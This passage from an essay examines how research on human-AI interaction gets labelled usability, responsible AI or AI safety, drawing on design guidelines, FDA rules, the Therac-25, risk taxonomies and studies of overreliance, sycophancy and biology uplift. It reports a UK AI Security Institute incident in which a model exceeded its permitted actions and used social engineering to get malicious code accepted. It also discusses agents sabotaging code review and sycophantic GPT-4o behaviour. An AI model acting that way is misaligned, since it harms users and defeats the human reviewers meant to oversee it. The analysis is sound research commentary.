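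The most ambitious AI forecasts also left little for HCI researchers to do. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could. Five years later the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which an ultraintelligent machine would design still better ones. If they were right, machines would soon handle screen layouts and command names too. Grudin saw the effects of such ambitions at MCC, an American research consortium founded in 1982 in response to Japan's AI programme. MCC turned down some HCI projects because they did not promise a tenfold increase in productivity.

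The fields also competed for money and students. US military funding for one large AI programme reached $400 million a year in 1988, in 2009 dollars. When the promised autonomous vehicles and battlefield systems failed to appear, the funders cut back, and HCI grew. Computer science departments hired HCI staff through the 1990s while support for AI students fell. By then, according to Lieberman (2009), people in HCI thought AI was unreliable and people in AI thought interfaces were cosmetic. Lieberman considered both views unjustified.

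This history bears on AI safety because Good's intelligence explosion is close to the recursive self-improvement that Yudkowsky later wrote about. Many HCI researchers would have first encountered the idea as part of a rival field's case for funding. Grudin warned in 2009 that researchers in neighbouring fields might regard exaggerated forecasts as unfair competition, and in his 2012 history he called forecasts of an ultraintelligent "Singularity" implausible. One historian's account doesn't establish what most of his colleagues believed about catastrophe, but it helps explain why they would describe a study of AI in terms of today's users and products.

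Grudin expected the fields to converge as machine learning moved onto ordinary computers. He named a few people who already worked in both, including Eric Horvitz, a former president of the main AI society who also co-wrote the next paper.

### A set of guidelines for products

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at Microsoft, turned two decades of scattered advice into a short list for designers. They collected 168 candidate guidelines from companies, articles and academic papers, and grouped these into 35 concepts. They then dropped the concepts that seemed too vague ("build trust"), too specific ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven members of the team tried these on 13 products and features, and merged, split or removed guidelines until they had 18.

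The main test used a version of heuristic evaluation, in which an inspector checks an interface against a list of rules. The team recruited 49 practitioners through HCI and design mailing lists at a large software company. Each one examined a feature of one of 20 popular products in ten categories, such as music recommenders, voice assistants and email filters, and looked for places where the product followed or broke each guideline. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 785 examples: 313 applications of a guideline, 277 violations, 89 neutral ratings and 106 cases where participants judged that the guideline did not apply. Finally, 11 experts compared the old and new wording of nine guidelines and preferred the new wording for all but one.

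Amershi and colleagues call the result "AI usability guidelines". They open by arguing that unpredictable behaviour confuses users, erodes their confidence and leads them to abandon the technology, which is a product designer's worry about adoption. They also mention dangers, including semi-autonomous cars that drivers can't properly understand or control, but in the products they tested, a mistake usually meant a poor song recommendation or a misplaced email.

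Several of the guidelines nevertheless concern human control. Applied to the programmer experiment, six of them would work roughly as follows.

| Guideline | Possible use in reviewing an agent's code |
|---|---|
| 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Show how often the agent's past changes contained errors |
| 8. Support efficient dismissal | Let the programmer reject a change in one step |
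| 9. Support efficient correction | Let the programmer restore the missing check without redoing everything |
| 10. Scope services when in doubt | Have the agent ask, or do less, when the request is unclear |
| 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Give the reason for each edit |
| 17. Provide global controls | Let the shop keep the agent out of permission code altogether |

Participants saw several guidelines, including 2, 11 and 17, violated much more often than applied. In 2018, companies were better at remembering a user's recent searches than at explaining a recommendation or letting users change how the system behaved. This may be the paper's most useful finding for researchers interested in oversight.

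The method also affected which guidelines stayed on the list. Two early candidates were to tell the user when to take control and to hand over to a human where appropriate. The team found few applications of either in the products it inspected, judged both to be instances of Guideline 10, and removed them as separate entries. That was reasonable for autocomplete and photo albums, but in an aircraft or a car, the handover to a human may be the most important moment even if it rarely happens.

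Amershi and colleagues also left out a principle from Horvitz's earlier work, that a system should choose its action in light of the costs, benefits and uncertainties. In its simplest form, a system that is right with probability *p* should act without asking only if *p* times the benefit of being right exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of being wrong. If a correct edit saves a programmer one minute and a wrong one wastes 1,000 minutes, the system should edit without asking only if it is more than 99.9% likely to be right. The team left this principle out because designers can't check it by looking at an interface. But it is the closest of the ideas the team considered to an engineer's definition of risk, and none of the 18 guidelines deals directly with how much harm a mistake could do.

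The researchers acknowledged that semi-autonomous vehicles, robot-assisted surgery and financial systems might need specialised guidelines, and that a system could follow all 18 of their own and still seriously affect people's livelihoods.

### Guidance for companies since then

Microsoft now offers its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* to product teams as a kit, with a workbook for deciding which guidelines to prioritise and a library of design examples. Google has a comparable resource, the People + AI Guidebook. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, found that practitioners used the Guidebook to solve design problems, but also to teach colleagues, communicate with other teams and write internal guidance. The practitioners wanted more help at the start of a project, when a team decides what problem to solve, to avoid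 building AI products that fail. Avoiding failed products is again a commercial concern, although a team that asked early whether an agent should edit billing code at all might also prevent a leak.

Advice on building AI agents puts more weight on consequences. OpenAI's 2025 guide told developers to bring in a person when an agent fails repeatedly or is about to do something sensitive, irreversible or costly, such as authorising a large refund. Anthropic's 2025 framework for agents also stressed human control before high-stakes decisions, citing its coding agent, which by default asks permission before modifying code. Both documents are still instructions for making products, but their advice is close to the experimental screen that singles out edits to permissions, passwords and payments.

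### Usability as a safety requirement

In medicine, usability engineering has long had safety as a second purpose. According to the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, the most important goal of usability engineering for these devices is to minimise hazards arising from use and then confirm that people can use the device safely and effectively. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, notes that the FDA uses "human factors engineering" and "usability engineering" largely as synonyms, so the agency's terms don't reflect the split between CHI and human factors. ISO took its definition of use error, with small changes, from the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices.

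DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, describes the process in four steps. A manufacturer first works out what errors people could make and which tasks are critical, meaning an error could cause serious harm. It then tests early versions with users to find dangers while the design can still change. To reduce those dangers, it prefers inherently safe design and protective measures such as alarms over instructions and training. Finally, it tests the finished device with representative users under realistic simulated conditions.

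In the programmer experiment, approving a change to permissions would be a critical task. The safest design might prevent the agent from changing permissions code at all. The new screen is a protective measure, and an email reminding programmers to be careful is the kind of remedy a manufacturer should rely on least. Final testing would need programmers working at their usual pace, with other tasks waiting, because people who know the study is about errors will probably read more carefully.

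The FDA wants to see the results before a risky device goes on sale. In slides on its 2016 guidance, the agency advises manufacturers to submit human factors data when a task done wrongly, or not done, could cause serious harm. In May 2026 it completed a further guidance document on what to submit. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that a company that modifies a device in a way that affects critical tasks may sometimes give a rationale instead of running new tests, but should include objective evidence that the existing protections still work. The guidance is not law, and the 2016 document, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, carries the label "nonbinding recommendations". Still, a manufacturer that ignores such advice has to persuade the agency in some other way.

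The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows what can happen without this kind of testing. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, killing or seriously injuring them. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays instead of the one for an electron beam, then quickly corrected it. The software did not register the correction, and the machine delivered an overdose. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The machine often stopped for minor faults and let operators resume with a single key. The operator pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose.

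Software faults caused the first of those overdoses, and a better screen would not have fixed them. The manufacturer had also removed hardware safeguards found in earlier models. But the second overdose depended on an obscure message and on a habit that operators had developed from using the machine. A test in which ordinary operators dealt with realistic faults could have revealed both problems.

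An earlier design change is more relevant to the usability label. Operators originally had to enter the treatment settings twice, once in the treatment room and once at the console, so that the computer could compare them. They complained that this took too long, and the manufacturer let them copy the settings by pressing the return key. This made the machine faster and more pleasant to use but removed an independent check. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, concluded in 1993 that making a machine as easy as possible to use may conflict with safety.

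### Methods, employers and outcomes

The methods of these studies don't justify the usability label. Device manufacturers and software companies both watch people try prototypes, record their mistakes and revise the design. A heuristic evaluation would work as well on an infusion pump as on a playlist if its list of rules suited pumps. When an error is rare and serious, the number of participants and the realism of the test may need to change, depending on what the researchers need to find out.

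The researchers' employer predicts the label "product usability" better than it justifies it. A software company whose customers can leave has good reason to study satisfaction, and its researchers will tend to publish the results as design advice. But companies that make radiation machines also sell products, and their usability engineers concentrate on injury because patients can die and a regulator asks for evidence.

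The remaining difference is the outcome a study measures. A study of speed, average success and satisfaction is usability research in the ordinary sense. Researchers who single out errors by the harm they could cause are also measuring safety, even if they work in a design team and present the paper at CHI. The programmer experiment measures both usability and safety. Review times and needless rejections show whether the screen is practical, while approvals of code that lacks the permission check show whether the screen protects anyone. "Usability" describes the second result poorly, because the people at risk are the shop's customers, who would never be given a questionnaire about the screen.

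## How the work came to be labelled responsible AI and present-day harm

Since the late 2010s, a large research community has studied AI with a focus on the people affected by a deployed system's mistakes, whether or not they chose to use it. Much research on human-AI interaction now appears at that community's conferences and under its labels, "responsible AI" and "present-day harm".

### Two conferences founded in 2018

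FAccT and AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, both began in 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which collected 942 FAccT papers and 833 AIES papers published up to July 2025, describes them as the main venues for what people usually call AI ethics. By 2018, organisations were already using machine learning in medical diagnosis and policing, so researchers could study real mistakes instead of forecasting them. At the first FAccT conference, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported tests of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

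*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, describes how the field turned its three values into research. Fairness researchers look for biases in data and models, accountability researchers ask which people or institutions should answer for a harm, and transparency researchers try to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that repeat old inequities. After a leak at the online shop, a safety researcher might ask why the agent treated the permission check as unnecessary, while an ethics researcher might ask why the shop let its customers' privacy depend on one hurried programmer.

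Human-AI interaction research fits easily into this programme, because breaking a usability result down by group turns it into a fairness result. Suppose a larger version of the programmer experiment found that the new screen raised the share of people who caught the missing check from 50% to 80% overall, but only to 55% among blind programmers who use screen-reading software. The researchers could write another paper for FAccT from the same data. To find out why the new screen helped those programmers less, they would use ordinary HCI methods, such as interviews and observation.

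Some researchers inside AI companies made the same connection. In 2022, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind presented a taxonomy of risks from language models at FAccT. One of its six areas was "human-computer interaction harms", alongside discrimination, misinformation and others. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and 11 colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that companies have well-staffed teams, separate from the developers, test for such risks. These teams could act as "ethics 'owners'". A researcher on such a team would probably have "ethics" or "responsible AI" in their job description whatever they studied, including overreliance.

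Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for both ethics and safety work, so the label doesn't by itself exclude safety. The labels "present-day" and "near-term" do more to separate ethics from safety work, because they suggest that the harms being studied are different from those that worry people who fear catastrophe.

### Four meanings of "near-term"

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, AIES 2020) argues that the distinction between near-term and long-term AI issues combines at least four separate distinctions. Prunkl and Whittlestone compared definitions from earlier publications and found that writers sometimes switched between meanings within a single definition. One guide to AI policy careers, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

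The first of the four dimensions is capabilities, meaning whether research concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones. The programmer experiment is near the current end, because companies already use the agent. But the researchers are testing the reviewers as much as the agent, and people's attention spans will be about the same in ten years. The result carries over to a stronger agent to the extent that the reviewers' mistakes come from haste and trust rather than from the way this particular agent behaves.

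Impacts are a separate matter, because a current system can have long-lasting effects. A bad approval might let a customer open a stranger's invoices the next day. But if thousands of companies get used to approving agents' work at a glance and stop training people to review it, the effect could last for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected the long-term effects of current systems, and they place their own work in this area. Their examples include injustices that today's algorithms could make irreversible, and changing expectations of privacy.

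The experiment supports some claims more strongly than others. If 30 of the 60 programmers with the ordinary screen approve the faulty change, the researchers can say that about half of similar programmers would do so, give or take 13 percentage points. They know less about how often such an approval leads to a leak. The claim about sabotage is more speculative still, though less so than it was. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an incident in the institute's own testing that summer. A model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model was deliberately trying to influence a human reviewer, but a single incident doesn't show how common such attempts are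 or how often they would succeed.

Extremity, the scale of the harm, depends almost entirely on what the code does. Leaked invoices are a modest harm, but the same inattention could be much worse at a company that runs an electricity grid, or at an AI laboratory where agents write the code that monitors other agents. The researchers would not be able to tell from the 120 programmers' answers which of these cases they were studying.

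Only capabilities and impacts are about time. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons for choosing a topic, and that people who treat them as claims about timing misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016, for example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't assume it was coming soon. People also work on present harms for different reasons. One researcher may think we owe most to those who are worst off, while another may doubt that anyone can do useful work on systems that don't exist yet. The label "present-day harm" on a paper is therefore poor evidence of what its authors believe about catastrophe.

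Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that the dimensions are related, since anyone who looks for the most extreme harms will usually have to tolerate more speculation. The experiment shows that they are only loosely related. It uses a current system and yields fairly certain measurements, but the harm it is relevant to could be small or very large, and could occur soon or much later.

### Two domains in the AI Risk Repository

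*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a large catalogue of risks extracted from existing lists and frameworks, appears to put human-AI interaction outside safety. Its March 2026 version sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into seven domains. "Human-computer interaction" is one domain and "AI system safety, failures & limitations" is another.

| Domain and subdomain | What it covers | Share of risks | Share of documents |
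|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-computer interaction** | | 7% | 52% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Misplaced trust, emotional or material dependence, use in situations the AI can't handle | 4% | 33% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | Handing key decisions to AI, loss of control over one's life, weakened thinking | 3% | 34% |
| **AI system safety, failures & limitations** | | 26% | 78% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Conflict with human goals or values, including deception and power-seeking | 7% | 49% |
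| Dangerous capabilities | Abilities that could cause mass harm, such as cyber-offence or weapons development | 5% | 26% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Errors and unreliable performance | 8% | 56% |
| Lack of transparency | Decisions that people can't explain, check or correct | 3% | 30% |
| AI welfare and rights | Treatment of AI systems that might be sentient | <1% | 3% |
| Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion or cascading failure among AI systems | 3% | 7% |

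The separation comes largely from how Slattery and colleagues built the scheme. They used best-fit framework synthesis, a method in which researchers choose the most suitable existing classification, try to sort everything into it, and then add or change categories for whatever does not fit. They started from the taxonomy the DeepMind team presented at FAccT because it was highly cited and unusually comprehensive. It already had an area for human-computer interaction but none for failures of the AI system itself. When they sorted their risks into its six areas, system failures were among the most common risks that did not fit, along with security weaknesses and failures of governance. They added a seventh domain for system failures.

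Human-computer interaction and safety are therefore separate domains because the original taxonomy included only the first. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of starting framework creates a particular "lens". If they had started with the 2021 agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which counts people's excessive deference to AI as a safety problem, they might well have filed overreliance under safety.

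The scheme also splits single events across categories. If an agent deleted the permission check by mistake, a coder would probably file the deletion under lack of robustness, the programmer's approval under overreliance, and the leaked invoices under privacy, each in a different domain. If the agent deleted the check on purpose, the deletion would move to the subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals, but the approval would stay under overreliance. Slattery and colleagues say that their domains overlap, but they assigned each risk to the single category that seemed most relevant.

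They also recorded whether each document described a risk as arising before or after deployment. For overreliance, 88% of the entries concerned the period after deployment and none the period before it. (The remaining 12% covered both or didn't specify.) For AI systems pursuing their own goals, only 33% concerned the period after deployment. These figures describe how people write about the risks, and help explain why overreliance looks like a present-day harm of finished products. But Slattery and colleagues counted a system as deployed only once end users had it, and a company's own programmers can approve an agent's bad code long before that. The documents they collected seem to omit this kind of overreliance, which is the kind someone worried about losing control of AI would most want to study.

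Slattery and colleagues list "AI safety" as a keyword for the whole project and didn't intend the seventh domain to mark the limits of AI safety. They didn't assess how likely or severe any risk was, and they have not yet formally tested whether outsiders would sort risks the same way. The repository can help an organisation find risks it has forgotten, but its domain names are weak evidence about which research could prevent a catastrophe.

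### The UK institute's change of name

The British government has made its own distinction and backed it with staff and money. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers gave the new body the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. They expected it to develop the "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding the risks. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

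According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", though Kyle also said its work "won't change". He told the UK Parliament that the name better matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

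Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, through projects such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, so his use of "security" included the possibility of losing control of AI. Critics focused on what he had left out. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, who was among those alarmed by the change.

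Kyle's line excluded discrimination but still allowed much research on how people use AI. The government's AI Security Institute lists "human influence" and "societal resilience" among its main areas of risk, beside cyber misuse and autonomous systems. Its human influence team has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants over two years, and found that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. The team's work also includes a 2026 study on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. The societal resilience team's concerns include overreliance, where human operators in critical national infrastructure rely on incorrect AI outputs.

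The programmer experiment could therefore fit the institute's present remit, particularly if the code ran a power station instead of a shop. The result about screen-reading software would be harder to place. It shows that the screen discriminates against some programmers, which is a matter for Kyle's department, but also that an attacker or a misaligned agent would have a better chance of getting bad code past them, which concerns the institute.

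### The distraction argument

Some researchers want more distance from AI safety because they think work on catastrophe diverts resources from people AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Its proponents say that talent, money and public attention are limited, existential risks are improbable, and existing harms fall hardest on marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller describe dealing with the speculative risks first as "deferred justice". The complaint is older than the current generation of AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote a 2016 article in which Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, called worries about existential risk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

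The argument assumes that the two kinds of work compete for the same resources, but they only sometimes do. A donor who stopped funding research on extinction might give the money to malaria prevention rather than to audits of hiring software. Money from people worried about catastrophe also sometimes supports work on present harms. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, paid for the AI Risk Repository, whose first domain is discrimination and toxicity. Competition for official attention is more serious, because a minister can prioritise only a limited number of subjects at an institute. In 2025 the British government removed bias from one institute's agenda.

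For human-AI interaction, the best reply is that some studies, including the programmer experiment, serve both purposes without extra work, so nobody has to wait for justice while researchers collect the data. The objection would apply again if a funder insisted on replacing the ordinary error with an elaborate plot that no current agent would attempt, because researchers would then learn less about the mistakes that reach customers now.

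A researcher who accepts the distraction argument may refuse the label "AI safety" to avoid supporting priorities that seem wrong to them. That is a reasonable political choice, but it doesn't show that the research is useless for preventing catastrophe.

### The scoping argument

Other people keep the fields apart by objecting to ethics research instead. Their objection, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that ethics researchers criticise whole social systems and make recommendations that engineers can't carry out. An engineer told to make a model more "just" or "inclusive" doesn't know which part of its design or training to change.

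This description fits some work. Weidinger and colleagues want to measure social harms, but they concede that some are "exceedingly difficult" to measure. One of their examples is a system's overall effect on human welfare, since people disagree about what welfare is. Another is race, because a test that treats it as a fixed attribute may misrepresent how discrimination works.

But demanding something engineers can measure also causes problems. Weidinger and colleagues describe how two datasets, built to test whether language software could work out whom a pronoun refers to, became common tests of bias in large models. The datasets measured associations between gender and occupation, and researchers later used the same measure for image generators. Some other tests of discrimination covered only binary gender or skin colour, so they could not detect bias by age, disability, religion or social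 class. An engineer could follow such tests exactly and still miss most of the problem. Safety research has similar difficulties because "human values" is no easier to program than "justice".

The better reply is that engineers can change more than a model's design and training. They can implement a list of sensitive edits in software and measure what share of programmers miss the deleted check. The scoping argument therefore has little force against experiments like this one. It applies more to whether the shop should have given an agent access to its customers' data at all, which managers or regulators may need to decide.

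### An attempt to cover both kinds of harm

Weidinger and colleagues propose a method of safety evaluation meant to serve both communities. They borrow from system safety, a branch of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson, who co-investigated the Therac-25 accidents. In this view, people and software in a complex system can combine to cause an accident even when each part passes its own test. They therefore recommend examining an AI system at three layers, each including more of the system's context than the last.

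The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts. Here, evaluators would measure how often the shop's coding agent deletes a permission check. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including usability, overreliance and the quality of code that a person and an AI produce together. The programmer experiment belongs to this layer. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment, some of which appear only at scale. If 1,000 shops used the same agent, it made five dangerous deletions a year in each, and reviewers caught 80% of them, 1,000 faulty changes would still reach customers every year. An attacker who learned which checks the agent tends to delete could look for the same gap in every shop.

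Each layer can matter for both ordinary and catastrophic harm. Weidinger and colleagues argue that ethical and safety risks were divided partly because they were assumed to arise at different times, and that advances in generative AI were "forcing a collapse" of the separate camps. This is persuasive about the risks, since the same model may insult a user and help someone plan a cyber-attack. But it was premature to expect the researchers to come together, because Roytburg and Miller found the two groups still mostly working apart in papers published up to 2025.

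They also cover the two kinds of harm unevenly. The detailed taxonomy in the 2023 paper includes cyber-attacks and dangerous biological information, but it has no separate entry for an AI system that pursues its own goals. It defines overreliance as emotional or material dependence, with the loss of skills as the example, so a programmer who wrongly approves one change fits the human interaction layer better than its overreliance entry. Evaluators could fill these gaps in the list of harms without changing the three layers.

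Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations that existed in October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities and few examined human interaction or wider effects. They proposed that model developers be mainly responsible for testing capabilities, governments and other outside bodies for testing systemic effects, and companies that build applications for testing human interaction, because those companies know their users and hold the data. The firm selling the coding agent would then run the programmer experiment itself. It would have good access to programmers, but also a commercial reason to present the results as advice on product design.

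## Studies that fit more than one label

The programmer experiment is hypothetical, but researchers have run many real studies like it. Four kinds are good tests of the labels because each could reasonably fit more than one: studies of overreliance, of sycophancy and emotional reliance, of AI help with dangerous biology, and of people who check the work of AI systems.

### Overreliance on AI advice

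By 2020, several teams had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in almost every study they reviewed, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together, so people would have done best to follow the AI's recommendations every time.

In their own experiment, presented at CHI 2021, they recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same with book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as a person (84% for the reviews, 65% for the logic questions), so always following the AI was a poor strategy. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence,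 and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the recommendation.

On all three tasks, people with AI help were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. For beer reviews, their accuracy was 89%, compared with 82% for people alone. But explanations added no significant benefit beyond the confidence score. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so losses on the AI's mistakes mostly offset gains on its correct answers. Book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's errors there unaided.

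Language models explain their answers by default, so the effect of explanations on users matters more now. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults hard factual questions along with answers from a fictional model. When the model gave a wrong answer with no explanation or links, participants got the question right 21.8% of the time. Adding an explanation lowered that to 17.2%, while adding links to sources raised it to 31.8%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so these figures don't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use.

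Access to advice can also stop people from admitting ignorance. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could consult an AI that was usually wrong. They almost stopped answering "I don't know". When nobody paid them for accuracy, they were right about a third as often as people without the AI. Paying for accuracy helped, but they still admitted ignorance much less often than people without the AI.

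The real study closest to the programmer experiment is *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026). They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. For example, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

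Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than the required check, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. In five tasks, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but misread the result. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

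A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent's code had openly failed in the task just before. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. That last figure comes from only six people, so it is only weak evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could point out which requirements nobody has tested, which is similar to listing every edit that affects permissions.

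The researchers worked at universities, Microsoft Research and the Allen Institute for AI. Bansal and colleagues, Kim and colleagues and Dissanayake and colleagues all classified their papers as "human-centered computing". None of them assumed that the AI was trying to deceive anyone, and that assumption would have changed the label. If the agent had left out the refunds because it expected reviewers not to notice, the study would be about sabotage, and people who work on catastrophic risk would count it as part of their field.

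### Sycophancy and emotional reliance

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version was sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote about the update as a company would write about a disappointing product. It described the model as overly flattering and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when learning from their feedback.

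On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It still appeared in the "Product" section of the company's website, but it reported that, besides flattering users, the model had fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI wrote that such behaviour "can raise safety concerns", and named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), the company concluded that it should test for personality problems as it would for any other safety risk. Within about a week, OpenAI had thus begun to change the label it gave the same fault, and had explained more about how that fault could hurt people.

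In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a written conflict and read an AI's response to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who received sycophantic responses were less willing to repair the conflict than those who received non-sycophantic ones, possibly because the sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. But they rated the responses as better, trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

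A company that measured only satisfaction and repeat use would therefore have preferred the sycophantic model. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who may never learn that an AI was involved. However, Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and intentions to apologise or make amends can fade or grow after the conversation.

Emotional reliance takes longer to study. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a text or voice chatbot and to different kinds of conversation, then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and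 socialize less. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more. They caution that heavy use alone can't explain the outcomes.

Both teams described their subject in psychological terms and measured present-day harms. Bo and colleagues cite both studies as examples of the recent growth in human research within AI safety and ethics, which they treat as one broad field.

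This work is most likely to count as alignment research if the participants' ratings are used to train a model. Companies train language models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. If those people prefer flattery, as Cheng's participants did, the model learns to win approval when its developers wanted it to be helpful. If Cheng's participants had been paid raters whose scores trained the next model, their preference would have caused misalignment as well as harming them. Feedback from ordinary users can also have this effect, since OpenAI's promised remedy included changes to how it collected and used that feedback.

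### Novices in a biology laboratory

"Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. Safety researchers are particularly interested in whether AI gives uplift to people who want to cause mass harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models helped beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used harmless substitutes, including a non-pathogenic virus.

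The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, all with minimal laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no instruction beyond safety and AI training. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

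Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but neither difference was statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The result is less reassuring than it looks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The team later combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before they failed. The models date from mid-2025 and were much weaker than those available at the end of 2026, and Hong and colleagues warned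 against treating their result as a worst case.

An HCI researcher would find the methods familiar. The team recorded participants' searches and conversations with the models and surveyed their opinions. Like Dissanayake and colleagues, they also used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about effort and frustration. The study suggested that beginners might get more from AI through better interfaces, such as guided prompts or augmented reality. In most HCI papers this would be a recommendation to designers, but here it is also a warning about how the risk could grow.

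Hong and colleagues list "AI Safety" and "Human Uplift Studies" among the keywords for their trial. Most of them work at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, and one also works at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies. People in AI safety accept the trial as safety research because it measured success at steps that could help someone make a dangerous virus. If the same participants had learned to grow cells for jobs at a vaccine manufacturer, the trial would have been research on education or usability, and the team would have hoped for a large effect.

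### People who check an AI's work

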